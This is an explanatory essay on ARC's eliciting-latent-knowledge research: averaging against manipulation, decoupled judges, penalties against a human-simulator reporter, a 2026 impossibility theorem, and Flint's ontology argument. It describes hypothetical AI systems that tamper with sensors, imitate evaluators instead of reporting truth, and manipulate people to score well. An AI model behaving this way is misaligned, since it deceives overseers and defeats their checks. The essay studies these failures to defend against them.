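Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which averaging gives the wrong answer even though nobody is manipulating anyone. Humans are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose slightly different air causes no immediate or obvious problem but slowly ruins people's judgement. An observer from today might not notice, because by the time the damage matters, it is too subtle and too remote from our experience to recognize.

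Suppose the AI considers 1,000 atmospheres that seem equally acceptable to Rosa, and only the normal one keeps her reasoning sound. In the other 999 she ends up loving paperclips, so we can use the same scores as before.

| | 1,000 advertisements | 1,000 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| Rosas who give paperclips 5 and ordinary life 80 | 999 | 1 |
| Rosas who give paperclips 100 and ordinary life 5 | 1 | 999 |
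| Average for the paperclip future | 5.1 | 99.9 |
| Average for the ordinary future | 79.9 | 5.1 |
| Future that averaging favours | Ordinary | Paperclips |

The median would be no better, since it would give the paperclip future 100 points. In reality, people who lost their judgement might develop many different obsessions, so paperclips would have fewer supporters. But the sound verdict would still come from only one Rosa in 1,000. An unusual verdict can result from manipulation or from sound reasoning that requires unusual conditions, and the scores alone don't show which.

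ARC's solution is to use the average by default, unless there is a good enough argument for departing from it. For example, the AI could argue that one situation is the most similar to the environment in which people have historically lived, and is therefore the most likely to turn out well. Normal air clearly fits that description, so the AI should follow the one Rosa who breathes it over the other 999. The same argument gives no reason to favour advertisement number 617 over the others, so the AI should use the average in that case.

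The AI can apply this rule without knowing why unfamiliar air damages judgement. It can follow the rule of thumb that individuals and groups should, where possible, keep living in conditions they are adapted to. When every option is new, it would look for the one most like the old conditions.

ARC rejects the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the AI. The marketer may already have paid to put number 617 on Rosa's screen tonight, so the default outcome could itself be the manipulation she needs protection from.

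Deciding which similarities matter is harder. People's distant ancestors didn't read books or go to school. If the AI simply favoured old conditions, it would trust a Rosa who couldn't read over one who could, although most of us would say that reading had improved her judgement. So the AI has to know which changes damage people's thinking and which improve it, or at least be cautious when it doesn't know. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a cautious AI could isolate people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

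They expect slow change and fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, because air, unlike a marketer, isn't trying to outwit anyone. They also see the problem as a general challenge for humanity if accelerating technology puts people in very new environments, rather than as an AI alignment problem in itself. People would face this challenge even without AI, but an AI that relies on people's future verdicts still has to solve it. A hostile AI could also exploit it by disguising manipulation as a harmless change of conditions, for instance by recommending a slightly different mixture of air for a new building on the grounds that it is cheaper to supply.

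### Judges from a different future

An AI working for Rosa could also manipulate her to make its work look good. ARC wants to judge the AI's plans for gaining resources by having it predict how happy future people will be with the results. Those people are better placed than Rosa is today to understand what happened. But making money in a competitive economy is difficult, and it may be much easier to make people happy with whatever they get.

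Suppose one plan invests Rosa's savings well, and another loses them but leaves her delighted with everything. If each future Rosa scores her own situation, the one with the good investment might give 70 points and the delighted one 100, so an AI that picks the higher score would lose the money. Christiano and colleagues propose that no one should judge a future they live in. If each Rosa scores the other's future instead, the delighted one gives the good investment 100, and the other might give the lost savings 10. Making people easy to please then no longer improves the score of the future they live in. Christiano and colleagues describe their proposal as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018, where judgements of a situation come from outside it.

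The judge can't visit the other future, so she has to ask the AI what it predicts will happen there. Her preferences may also differ from those of the people she is judging. For example, a Rosa who has come to love city life might give a low score to a future in which another Rosa is happily running a farm. ARC lists such differences among the serious complications, but thinks the basic idea can probably work.

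A judge may also find a future so strange that she can't tell what is good about it, and be tempted to score it by whether the people there say they are happy. If she does, they are in effect judging their own future again, and the AI can once more improve its score by making them easy to please. The danger is smaller if the judge comes from shortly before the future she is judging, because less will have changed.

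Separating the judges from the people they judge stops the AI from gaining by making people easy to please, but it doesn't replace averaging. A Rosa who has seen advertisement 617 will favour paperclips in any future she examines, including those she doesn't live in. Averaging is meant to deal with people like her, who have been manipulated into wanting a particular thing.

### Choices that nobody made

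Rosa will watch at most one of the 1,000 advertisements, so the AI has to predict what she would have thought after watching each of the others. This is relatively easy if the AI itself is choosing the advertisement, because it may already have predicted the consequences of the alternatives, but much harder if a rival is choosing.

Suppose the rival will show Rosa number 617 no matter what her own AI does. Her AI considers 1,000 ways to spend the evening, and in all of them she later loves paperclips. If the AI averages only over its own options, the paperclip future gets 100 points. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the set of possible worlds to include those that could result from adversaries' actions.

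With several adversaries, the AI has to vary all of their choices at once. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 advertisements to choose from, and each has found the one in its set that makes Rosa love paperclips. If the AI varies only one rival's choice, the other rival's advertisement still converts her. Of the 1,000,000 possible pairs of advertisements, 999 × 999 = 998,001 leave Rosa's values unchanged. Only 1,999 pairs, or about 0.2 percent, convert her, so averaging works again once the AI considers every pair.

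When the AI imagines these other choices, it should ask what Rosa would think if she had seen one of the other advertisements that the rival considered, without assuming that the rival had found another way to manipulate her. The rival chose number 617 because it wanted paperclips. If the AI explains a different choice by supposing that the rival wanted staples, it will imagine the rival picking the advertisement that makes Rosa love staples. Averaging over rivals with different goals would then produce 1,000 manipulated Rosas with different obsessions.

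To answer such questions in detail, the AI may need to be as sophisticated as the rival. If it has no idea that the rival exists, it can't protect Rosa. Christiano and colleagues think the AI will most likely fall in between, understanding in the abstract that a rival is at work but unable to tell which actions it considered. They hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict the rival's effect on Rosa will also let it predict what she would have thought without that influence. They call this plausible but far from certain.

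An honest narrow reporter doesn't fill this gap, because the AI may never have considered a question like "Would I love paperclips if I had seen advertisement 12?" ARC said getting answers might therefore require a step beyond eliciting latent knowledge. It knew of no other approach to alignment that needed counterfactuals for similar reasons, and didn't know whether its problem would depend on the same philosophical questions as other work on counterfactuals.

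### How much of the sufficiency claim survives

Honest narrow answers can show that people are alive and unhurt, but not that nobody is manipulating what they will come to want. Narrow answers are therefore enough only when combined with some other protection against subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues' "current best guess" about how to provide that protection is averaging, but they say much more work is needed to find out whether it is viable.

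They use this guess to argue only that researchers shouldn't reject an elicitation method just because it can't recognise subtle manipulation. A plausible guess is enough to support that. If there were no way round the problem, they say, it might be better to focus on methods that could be developed into more ambitious ones.

Deploying a powerful AI would require stronger evidence. The case of the atmospheres is enough to reject simple averaging under the standard ARC applies to training strategies. The amended version works only if the AI can recognise which conditions people need to think well. ARC gives examples of the reasoning it means, but it doesn't give a procedure that a builder could submit to the same test.

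## Whether the narrow problem is easier to solve

ARC recommended starting with narrow elicitation even if safety turned out to require more. The narrow problem could be easier because any solution to an ambitious version would also solve it, because researchers can more easily tell when an attempt has failed, or because a working method is closer. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

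A reporter that answered every question correctly, including whether a fruit built from atoms is a strawberry, would also say whether the diamond is in the vault. The narrow problem therefore can't be harder than building that reporter, but it may not be much easier, because it may contain nearly all the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it contains much of the difficulty of aligning AI in general. The narrow problem could also be harder than some other ambitious problems, such as teaching people new concepts, which doesn't require honest answers about the diamond.

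ARC's best reason for starting with the narrow version is that its failures are easy to recognise. If a reporter reports that the diamond is safe when the predictor represents it as stolen, nobody needs a theory of value to agree that the reporter has failed. Christiano and colleagues list problems they can set aside at first, including the incoherence of human values, the nature of agency and the right decision theory. They expect some of these to come back, but think it will be easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete case requires one. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that theoretical work on alignment gets too little feedback. Clear failures provide some feedback, and ARC can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build one. But a problem may have no solution even when failures are easy to recognise.

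In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of progress within a year that would completely change the outlook at 25 percent. His co-authors held different views. A worst-case solution must work however training has shaped the predictor, so a method that usually works might exist even if no worst-case solution does. ARC gave no odds for ambitious elicitation, though it doubted that its own methods could be extended to it. ARC also didn't know whether differences in ontology made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty, since a predictor might run learning or planning processes of its own, with knowledge that a reporter would miss.

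In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose methods, offering prizes of up to $50,000. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including 24 honourable mentions, it gave away $274,000.

All these proposals faced an obstacle that narrowing the questions does not remove. A human simulator answers "Is the diamond in the room?" wrongly when the camera picture would fool a person, however plain the question is. A narrow question has a definite right answer, but training still has to select a reporter that gives it over a human simulator, when the two agree on every training example. ARC first tried to find examples on which they would disagree.

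### Better examples

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what happened. The camera's software might have 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer checks for three others, finds no sign of them, and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer makes the same mistake, but the direct translator answers correctly.

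However, training could produce a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues point out that this reporter would go wrong only where the predictor had missed the trick, and the direct translator would go wrong in those cases too. The examples again do not distinguish between the two reporters. Later, a powerful AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the reporter that imitates a careful observer would not report the tampering.

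AI assistants could teach the operator about transistors. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely, such as having two of them debate in front of a human judge, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these work. The remaining problem is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent adjusts a predictor in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone could follow the change, while science proceeds by changes that people understand, so science might need far more computation to reach the same knowledge. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take much more computation to train. Since a solution is allowed only about as much computation as training the original model, it could reach that limit while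 the predictor still contains knowledge that its best-informed users lack, and a reporter could then imitate those users.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, skips the science and searches directly for the change to a person's picture of the world that would let them best predict what the camera shows. But the picture that predicts best may not include a diamond. Someone who had learned to forecast every pixel from the values of unfamiliar fields might not know which forecasts to label "diamond safe".

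ARC compares this situation to receiving the code of a simulation we live in, along with a program that displays it as video. We might need only a few years to work out which parts of the code represent the objects we know, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. But ARC wanted a procedure for finding the match, and a simple search for a reporter that fits people's labels could produce the human simulator again.

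### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If two reporters do equally well on every example, training could still select one based on how that reporter works. ARC considered adding various penalties to the loss, beginning with one on complexity. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty therefore seems to favour the translator, unless the predictor is so detailed that the definitions become longer than the simulator's model of people.

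Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead. The people in their example live in such a world and can observe only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have learned to think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally, and an "E", which has size 13 and moves along a row or column. They call regions that confuse them "active", and these regions emit a D in 2 percent of steps and an E in 0.1 percent.

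The predictor considers many possible histories of the grid's cells, discards those that contradict the observed counts, and uses the rest to predict future counts. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that an E is at a certain spot. The direct translator looks up the exact pattern of cells that makes an E and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain that pattern there. The human simulator takes only the predicted counts and works out what people would conclude from those counts, using their rules about objects.

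The translator has to store every cell of every pattern, so it grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The people's rules hardly grow, because describing the size and speed of a million-cell object takes only a few more digits. As an invented example, suppose there are ten kinds of object, no pattern can be described more briefly than by listing its cells, and the people's rules take about 5,000 bits.

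| Square that each object fills | Bits to store the patterns | Bits to store the people's rules | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 cells | 250 | about 5,000 | Direct translator |
| 20 by 20 cells | 4,000 | about 5,000 | Direct translator |
| 100 by 100 cells | 100,000 | about 5,000 | Human simulator |

"Is there an E here?" is as narrow as a question can be, since the cells fully determine the answer. Yet the penalty still favors the wrong reporter once the objects are large enough. The example doesn't show that real predictors are like this, but ARC notes that existing networks already look complicated enough inside that translating them would be complicated too.

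A penalty on computation time can fail in the same world, because checking a large pattern means checking every cell. But ARC has more hope for this penalty, because the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason afresh from the video. This is an advantage only if the training cases make that reasoning hard. Some cases are too hard to help, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, which neither reporter could do. ARC left open whether somebody could assemble cases that the translator can answer quickly but the simulator can answer only slowly.

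ARC's next idea was to penalize reporters for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, and the simulator needs it. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

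In the counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera, leaving no clue that a person could find, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer sooner than the translator, but wrongly, by saying "yes" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so.

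Another option would be to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A simulator needs only the video from a predictor, whereas a translator works only with predictors that use the language it translates. The simulator can avoid this penalty by including a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. This adds little to the simulator if the description is short, as it can be even for a predictor that tracks a great deal. For example, a predictor based on the Game of Life can track an enormous number of cells with a few simple rules.

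Finally, ARC considered comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose some plans repeatedly access a certain place in the computer's memory, which often corrupts the camera. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault successfully defending the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People assign each a 1 percent chance. When the diamond looks safe, a simulator therefore divides its answers evenly between tampering and a successful defence.

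| How often the reporter describes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| A successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | about 0.5% | less than 1% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | about 0.5% | about 6% |

The simulator almost never describes both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. This odd pattern comes from reasoning backwards from the video, and training could penalize it. But a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers until they pass people's checks. To do this, it would need information about where people's expectations about the video are wrong, which seems to require many runs of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues think a smaller model might be enough. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could reveal many of people's mistakes using a tiny fraction of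 the compute needed for translation.

ARC describes this argument as very far from watertight and thinks some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage. Under the worst-case method, ARC rejected each penalty once it had a plausible story of how that penalty could fail. But the stories differ, and ARC had not found a single obstacle that would defeat every possible penalty. It first thought that the core of the problem was finding any loss that favors the translator. By the end of 2021, it thought that several of its techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem, and it was no longer sure that there was a fundamental difficulty.

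### What the 2026 theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues later proved that a large class of methods, those that judge a model only by its answers, faces a fundamental difficulty. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which some represent chance events, one the agent's answer, and another its reward. In their main example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no instrument for it, so they can't make the reward depend directly on whether the sun shone. An evaluator has to guess, and the AI earns a reward when its answer matches the guess.

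Here, an agent is a rule for how to answer under every possible change of circumstances, such as a hotter climate or a jammed wind gauge. It is "robustly capable" over a set of circumstances if its answers earn the highest expected reward in all of them. An evaluation simulator, the general form of ARC's human simulator, gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. The evaluator makes a "learnable mistake" if the agent, based on what it can observe, would expect the evaluator's verdict to differ from the truth.

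Under Theorem 5.1, learnable mistakes in training make it certain that training will produce the simulator. Under Theorem 5.2, an "indifferent" training strategy may produce the simulator even with perfect labels. A strategy is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any robustly capable agent.

This example uses invented numbers for the agent that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. In one training set of 1,000 programs, every fault is obvious and the engineer labels every program correctly. In another set of the same size, 20 programs contain a timing fault that the agent can recognise but the engineer always misses. In later use, 300 out of 1,000 programs have faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

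| 1,000 programs | Honest agent agrees with engineer | Simulator agrees with engineer | Honest agent is right | Simulator is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no mistakes in the labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training, 20 learnable mistakes | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Later use, 300 subtle faults | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |

Each agent is rewarded for agreeing with the engineer. If the engineer's labels contain 20 learnable mistakes, the honest agent scores lower than the simulator, so training that finds the highest-scoring agent can't produce the honest one. If the labels are perfect, both agents get full marks and the scores don't favor either. Random mistakes do less harm, because if the engineer mistyped 20 labels unpredictably, giving the true answer would still be the best way to match the labels.

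Friedl and colleagues prove Theorem 5.2 by describing an agent whose goal is to match the evaluator everywhere. In training, it behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is the truth, so an indifferent strategy might produce it. This follows almost directly from the definition of indifference. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies the assumption that a guaranteed solution has to break.

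Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and people share variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their setting therefore has no border cases or unfamiliar concepts, and the agent already represents "this code is correct" as people do. Without shared variables, they remark, it might be unclear even what an honest answer would be. These assumptions make their problem simpler than narrow elicitation, but training on behaviour alone still can't guarantee honesty, so the difficulty doesn't come from asking the reporter for too much.

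Narrow questions help developers avoid the situation in Theorem 5.1, because people make fewer mistakes about plain facts. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only clear errors, having an AI point out ways in which people might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that affect the reporter most. If training needed a billion examples without one error, people's error rate could be no more than about one in a billion, which ARC thought might be achievable with enough care. In borderline cases, by contrast, there may be no agreed answer to check, and people's verdicts may follow habits that a model can learn. Narrow questions give developers a better chance of clean labels, but even with clean labels failure is still possible, though no longer certain.

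ARC's penalties were attempts to avoid indifference between the honest agent and the simulator, but its counterexamples show that a penalty may favor the simulator. Demanding more capability would not help either, because both would pass the test. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to provide feedback. Developers could then reward answers that match what the model internally represents, provided they can find the representation.

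### Asking only whether the cause is normal

By late 2022, ARC had turned almost entirely to looking inside the model. Its method checks whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as in a set of trusted cases. The method can raise an alarm but can't locate the diamond, so it solves a narrower problem than narrow elicitation does. But it doesn't need a reporter trained on people's answers, so there are no answers for a human simulator to imitate, although people still have to choose the trusted cases.

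One of ARC's proposed tests uses the Game of Life again. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, two sensors each report whether a single cell is alive. In every trusted case where the second sensor responds exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, has triggered both. In a new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart, producing the same readings from a different cause. ARC expects ordinary training to handle this toy problem, since a human simulator would have no particular advantage in it. A method that solved it by comparing causes would be more interesting, because it might also work where ordinary training fails. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 paper that shares its title with Matolcsi's post, tests the general idea on language models.

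The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether one of those explanations covers a new case. It identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect anyone can do it efficiently.

The checking could also fail if a model's output can have two different causes that no efficient method can tell apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. A prime passes for every a. Nearly every other number fails for many choices of a, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, always pass.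 The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor of 561, all divide 560.

Suppose people know only Fermat's test and use "prime" to mean a number that always passes it. They will nearly always be right about numbers picked at random. But if they search for a "prime" greater than 3 that is divisible by 3, the first number they find will be 561, because no actual prime qualifies. Similarly, smiling faces on camera usually mean that people are happy, but an AI that searches for plans that show smiling faces may settle on tampering if real happiness is harder to achieve.

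Better tests for primes exist. If n is a prime above 2, only two smaller numbers, 1 and n − 1, have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For 561 there are others, such as 67, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. The Rabin–Miller test detects numbers like 561 by looking for these extra square roots of 1. But people knew Fermat's test for many years before they found such tests in the 1970s. Training might likewise find a predictor that responds to both real safety and tampering, but be unable to find anything that distinguishes the two.

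Such a predictor could not report tampering even if it were honest. Its reporter arguably wouldn't have failed at narrow elicitation, because the model wouldn't know about the tampering, but the AI could still choose a disastrous plan. ARC's penalties wouldn't help, since no penalty can make gradient descent find a translator it can't learn. Understanding the network's internals wouldn't help either if there were no efficient way to recognise tampering.

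The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post contains no actual example of two clearly distinct causes that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. Even so, Christiano gave only about a 20 percent chance that some general principle makes distinct causes distinguishable and is enough to rule out tampering. Without such a principle, a worst-case method would need to exploit something else about tampering. One fallback is to make fooling the sensors harder than carrying out the task, but the owner would then be back in the contest with the vault's AI that ARC had hoped to avoid.

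### Where ARC's work stands

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on explanations. According to its *Competing with sampling*, in 2025 it adopted the more specific goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. If people understood how the network worked, they should be able to get a better estimate for the same effort by analysing its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes.

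ARC now has an algorithm that does this for the multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. Given the weights, it estimates the average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. Its error is bounded only on average over many possible settings of the weights, so the estimate could be poor for the particular weights that training would produce. The vault's predictor would be a trained network, and probably much more complicated than a multilayer perceptron.

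In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned as executive director that year, describes a plan to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and build a better loss from those predictions. The plan assumes that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely, and that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

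Christiano's 50 percent from 2021 was about whether a worst-case solution exists, not whether ARC would finish in time, so the 10 percent does not revise it. He still believes that explanations would let developers define a loss by what causes the sensor readings. But he says in a footnote that ARC has not spent much time recently on the question about normal causes, because the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

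## Whether a narrow solution would grow into an ambitious one

ARC treats narrow elicitation as a problem researchers can solve without first working out how people would apply words like "diamond" or "healthy" in very strange situations. In early 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint questioned this in a post on the implications of automated ontology identification, written in response to ARC's request for feedback. Flint argued that if a method could safely take a reporter even slightly beyond the cases people can judge, developers could apply it repeatedly until the reporter had extended a human concept to every case. He found this very hard to believe and took it as a reason to doubt that such a method is possible. He hoped to turn the argument into a proof but did not manage to.

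### A method that always gains one case

Flint considers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of cases in which it has a true answer. Some of these form the "easy set", which people can recognise as easy and answer perfectly. He then defines two properties of a reporter:

- It is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
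- It is *helpful* if it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

An automated ontology identifier, in Flint's sense, is a method that takes correct labels for easy cases and finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. A conservative reporter avoids wrong "yes" answers, which are the dangerous mistakes because a "yes" lets a plan go ahead. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a reporter that always answers "no" is conservative and one that always answers "yes" is helpful.

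The method also gets a predictor and a record of everything the predictor computes. It has to succeed only if the predictor does "useful computation", which means that some simple function of this record would give conservative and helpful answers. For example, the function might average the activity of two neurons and answer "yes" when the average is high. Flint doesn't specify how simple the function must be. A looser standard makes useful predictors easier to get but the right function harder to find.

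Here is the process on six invented cases. Only the first two are easy. A dash means "no" by default, because no reporter has yet output "yes" and nobody has labelled the case.

| Case | True answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens all night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar carries the diamond out in plain view | No | No | No | No | No |
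| Machinery nobody can follow moves the diamond to a hidden safe inside the vault | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI drives off a robber by means nobody can follow | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| A robber grabs the diamond, and the AI recovers it before it leaves the vault | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | – | – | – | – |

In the first round, the new reporter must say "yes" to at least one of the last four cases, and it can't be the fake, because that would be a wrong "yes". If it says "yes" to the hidden safe, the developers can add this case to their training data as if a person had labelled it, since the reporter is never wrong when it says "yes". They then train another predictor, perhaps on sound recordings instead of video, and use the method to find a reporter for it, which must settle at least one more case. The developers keep all the earlier reporters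 and accept a "yes" from any of them, which is safe because none of them says "yes" wrongly.

After three rounds no "yes" cases remain, and the default answer for the fake is correct. Two labels have produced six right answers, and the reasoning would be the same for six billion cases. Flint assumes that developers can always find another useful predictor while cases remain to be gained. If so, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly. (He says it stops once the easy set contains every case. Strictly, it stops once the easy set contains every "yes" case, because a conservative reporter never adds the others.) He acknowledges that he has not shown that the process would get that far.

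The result would be what Flint calls an oracle, made from a limited set of plain facts. If the cases include situations that nobody has imagined, the oracle has extended the concept of a diamond to all of them, which solves model splintering for that concept. Flint thinks nobody could do this without knowing a good deal about what people value, but the developers deliberately kept questions of value out of the data. He sees no formal contradiction in this, but he is puzzled about where the knowledge came from.

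Flint also considered using David Wolpert's theorem that a device inside a deterministic universe cannot infer the opposite of its own output. He expected the theorem to rule out only questions that refer to the device itself, not questions about diamonds.

### How people extend their concepts

Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, reports a related claim that came out of conversations with Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi. Because ARC leaves people to judge the plans, the training questions can be neutral ones about where the diamond is. But a plan may lead to a situation so new that people would have to revise their concepts to describe it. According to Miles, how they revise them depends on their values, so a reporter could learn exactly how people use a concept today and still be unable to tell how they would extend it.

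Flint gives the example of a paragliding event he attended, where everyone was either a licensed or an unlicensed pilot and the distinction mattered for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. Someone worried about accidents might have grouped the newcomer with the licensed pilots, while someone worried about the law might have grouped them with the unlicensed ones. Both are sensible ways to extend the distinction, and a complete list of who had held a licence until then would not show which one to use.

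In the discussion under his post, Flint gave an example in which the wrong extension is fatal. A robot is going to operate on a pet dog, and one possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work. But many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. The mirrored dog couldn't live on any food now on Earth, so it would starve. An owner who didn't know about this would be mystified by the death, since even an autopsy would show nothing wrong with the organs. Mirroring the diamond, by contrast, would bother nobody, and people would still say it was in the vault.

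A reporter might learn from ordinary cases that a dog is still healthy, and a diamond still in the vault, after somebody moves it across the room or turns it around. Mirroring is another simple geometric operation, but it would harm the dog and not the diamond. Flint asks how the reporter could know this, and concludes that it would have to know what we value in a dog and in a diamond.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because whether the dog can digest its food is a plain fact. A predictor that forecasts the dog's death may well represent that fact, and the reporter can pass it on without any values. The reporter needs values to decide whether "healthy" still applies. Mirroring also moves the dog's heart to the other side of its chest, which its owner wouldn't mind, so the reporter has to treat digestion as more important than the position of the heart. Neutral training data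 may already teach it to do this. If the data includes dogs that couldn't digest their food, people will have labelled them unhealthy, partly because they care whether dogs live.

One commenter made the same point about the pilots. Everyone at the event had been either licensed and experienced or neither, so a system could detect that the newcomer had only one of the two properties and decline to classify that person. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The commenter added that the system would need some preference for natural concepts, or it might learn that "unlicensed" means being called John, Sarah or Kelly. The commenter had some hope that this is practical, because image generators produce faces that were not in their training data without producing things that aren't faces.

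Flint agreed that we want out-of-distribution detection, but said the requirement is subtle. A diamond in a new corner of the vault is also unlike anything in the training data, but the reporter should still answer confidently in that case. It needs to detect when a case is unfamiliar in a way that matters to us. On the image generators, he replied that even if a model generates faces flawlessly, there is no guarantee that a reporter will be reliable when it uses the model's internal computation for another purpose, such as judging from a photograph whether someone is lying.

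### Whether the rounds can continue

Several commenters thought Flint's surprising conclusion came from a surprising assumption, that developers can always find another useful predictor. One argued that this is possible only if information appears from nowhere or the easy set already contains all the information about the remaining cases. The same commenter saw no reason why a solution to ARC's problem should need such an assumption.

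Another commenter objected that the set of cases changes its meaning during the argument. Flint begins with cases where the question has a clear answer and lets the developers leave out the rest. By the end, he is worried about cases where the answer depends on what people want. A seventh case in the table might have a machine grind the diamond to dust and leave the dust in the vault. If the developers leave this case out, the process ends with right answers to six clear questions and doesn't extend to anything people would argue about. If they include it, Flint's assumption now implies that a predictor's internal computation can point to the right answer about the dust, which nobody had a reason to believe.

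This objection is most damaging when the argument is read as a claim about narrow elicitation, because the narrow problem covers only the six clear cases. In a reply to a different question, Flint offers a defence: he promised useful predictors to make the method's job easier, and a method that works without the promise should also work with it. That is a fair way to avoid asking too much of the method. But the process also needs the promise to hold in every round, and a method can work well on one predictor even if no one can find the next.

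#### Learning from one's own answers

A further objection is that repetition cannot create information. Suppose the training labels leave a 70 percent chance that people would call a certain object a diamond. If the developers record "yes" and train on that answer, the next reporter will assign a higher probability, though nobody has learned anything about how people use the word. One commenter concluded that the answer to any case the process can settle must already follow from the original training data. Another argued from probability theory that someone who has drawn every possible conclusion from the evidence cannot learn more by treating those conclusions as new evidence.

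Flint accepted this, and said that the sense that repetition can't work was his main reason for writing the post. But he did not think it settled the matter, because nobody knows how much the original data implies. The rounds might be steps in a long calculation that works out what the data already implied, as a proof can take many steps without adding any axioms. The first commenter agreed that repetition might then succeed, but thought an ordinary classifier would probably do just as well in a single round.

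Each round may also use new recordings, which do contain information. A microphone can help establish what happened in the vault, for example by revealing a robber the camera missed, but it can't show whether people would call diamond dust a diamond. New sensors could therefore let a narrow reporter cover more and more of the clear cases without helping it with the unclear ones.

#### Errors that add up

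Flint requires that a reporter never be wrong when it says "yes", and no real system could meet that standard. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of adding none in 100 rounds would be about 37 percent. A commenter gave a more extreme example, a vault with 20 on-off controls and therefore 2²⁰, or about a million, possible settings, half of them safe. Starting from 20 known settings and gaining one per round, the process would need about 524,000 rounds. If one addition in 1,024 were wrong, it would make about 512 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be about 1 in 10²²².

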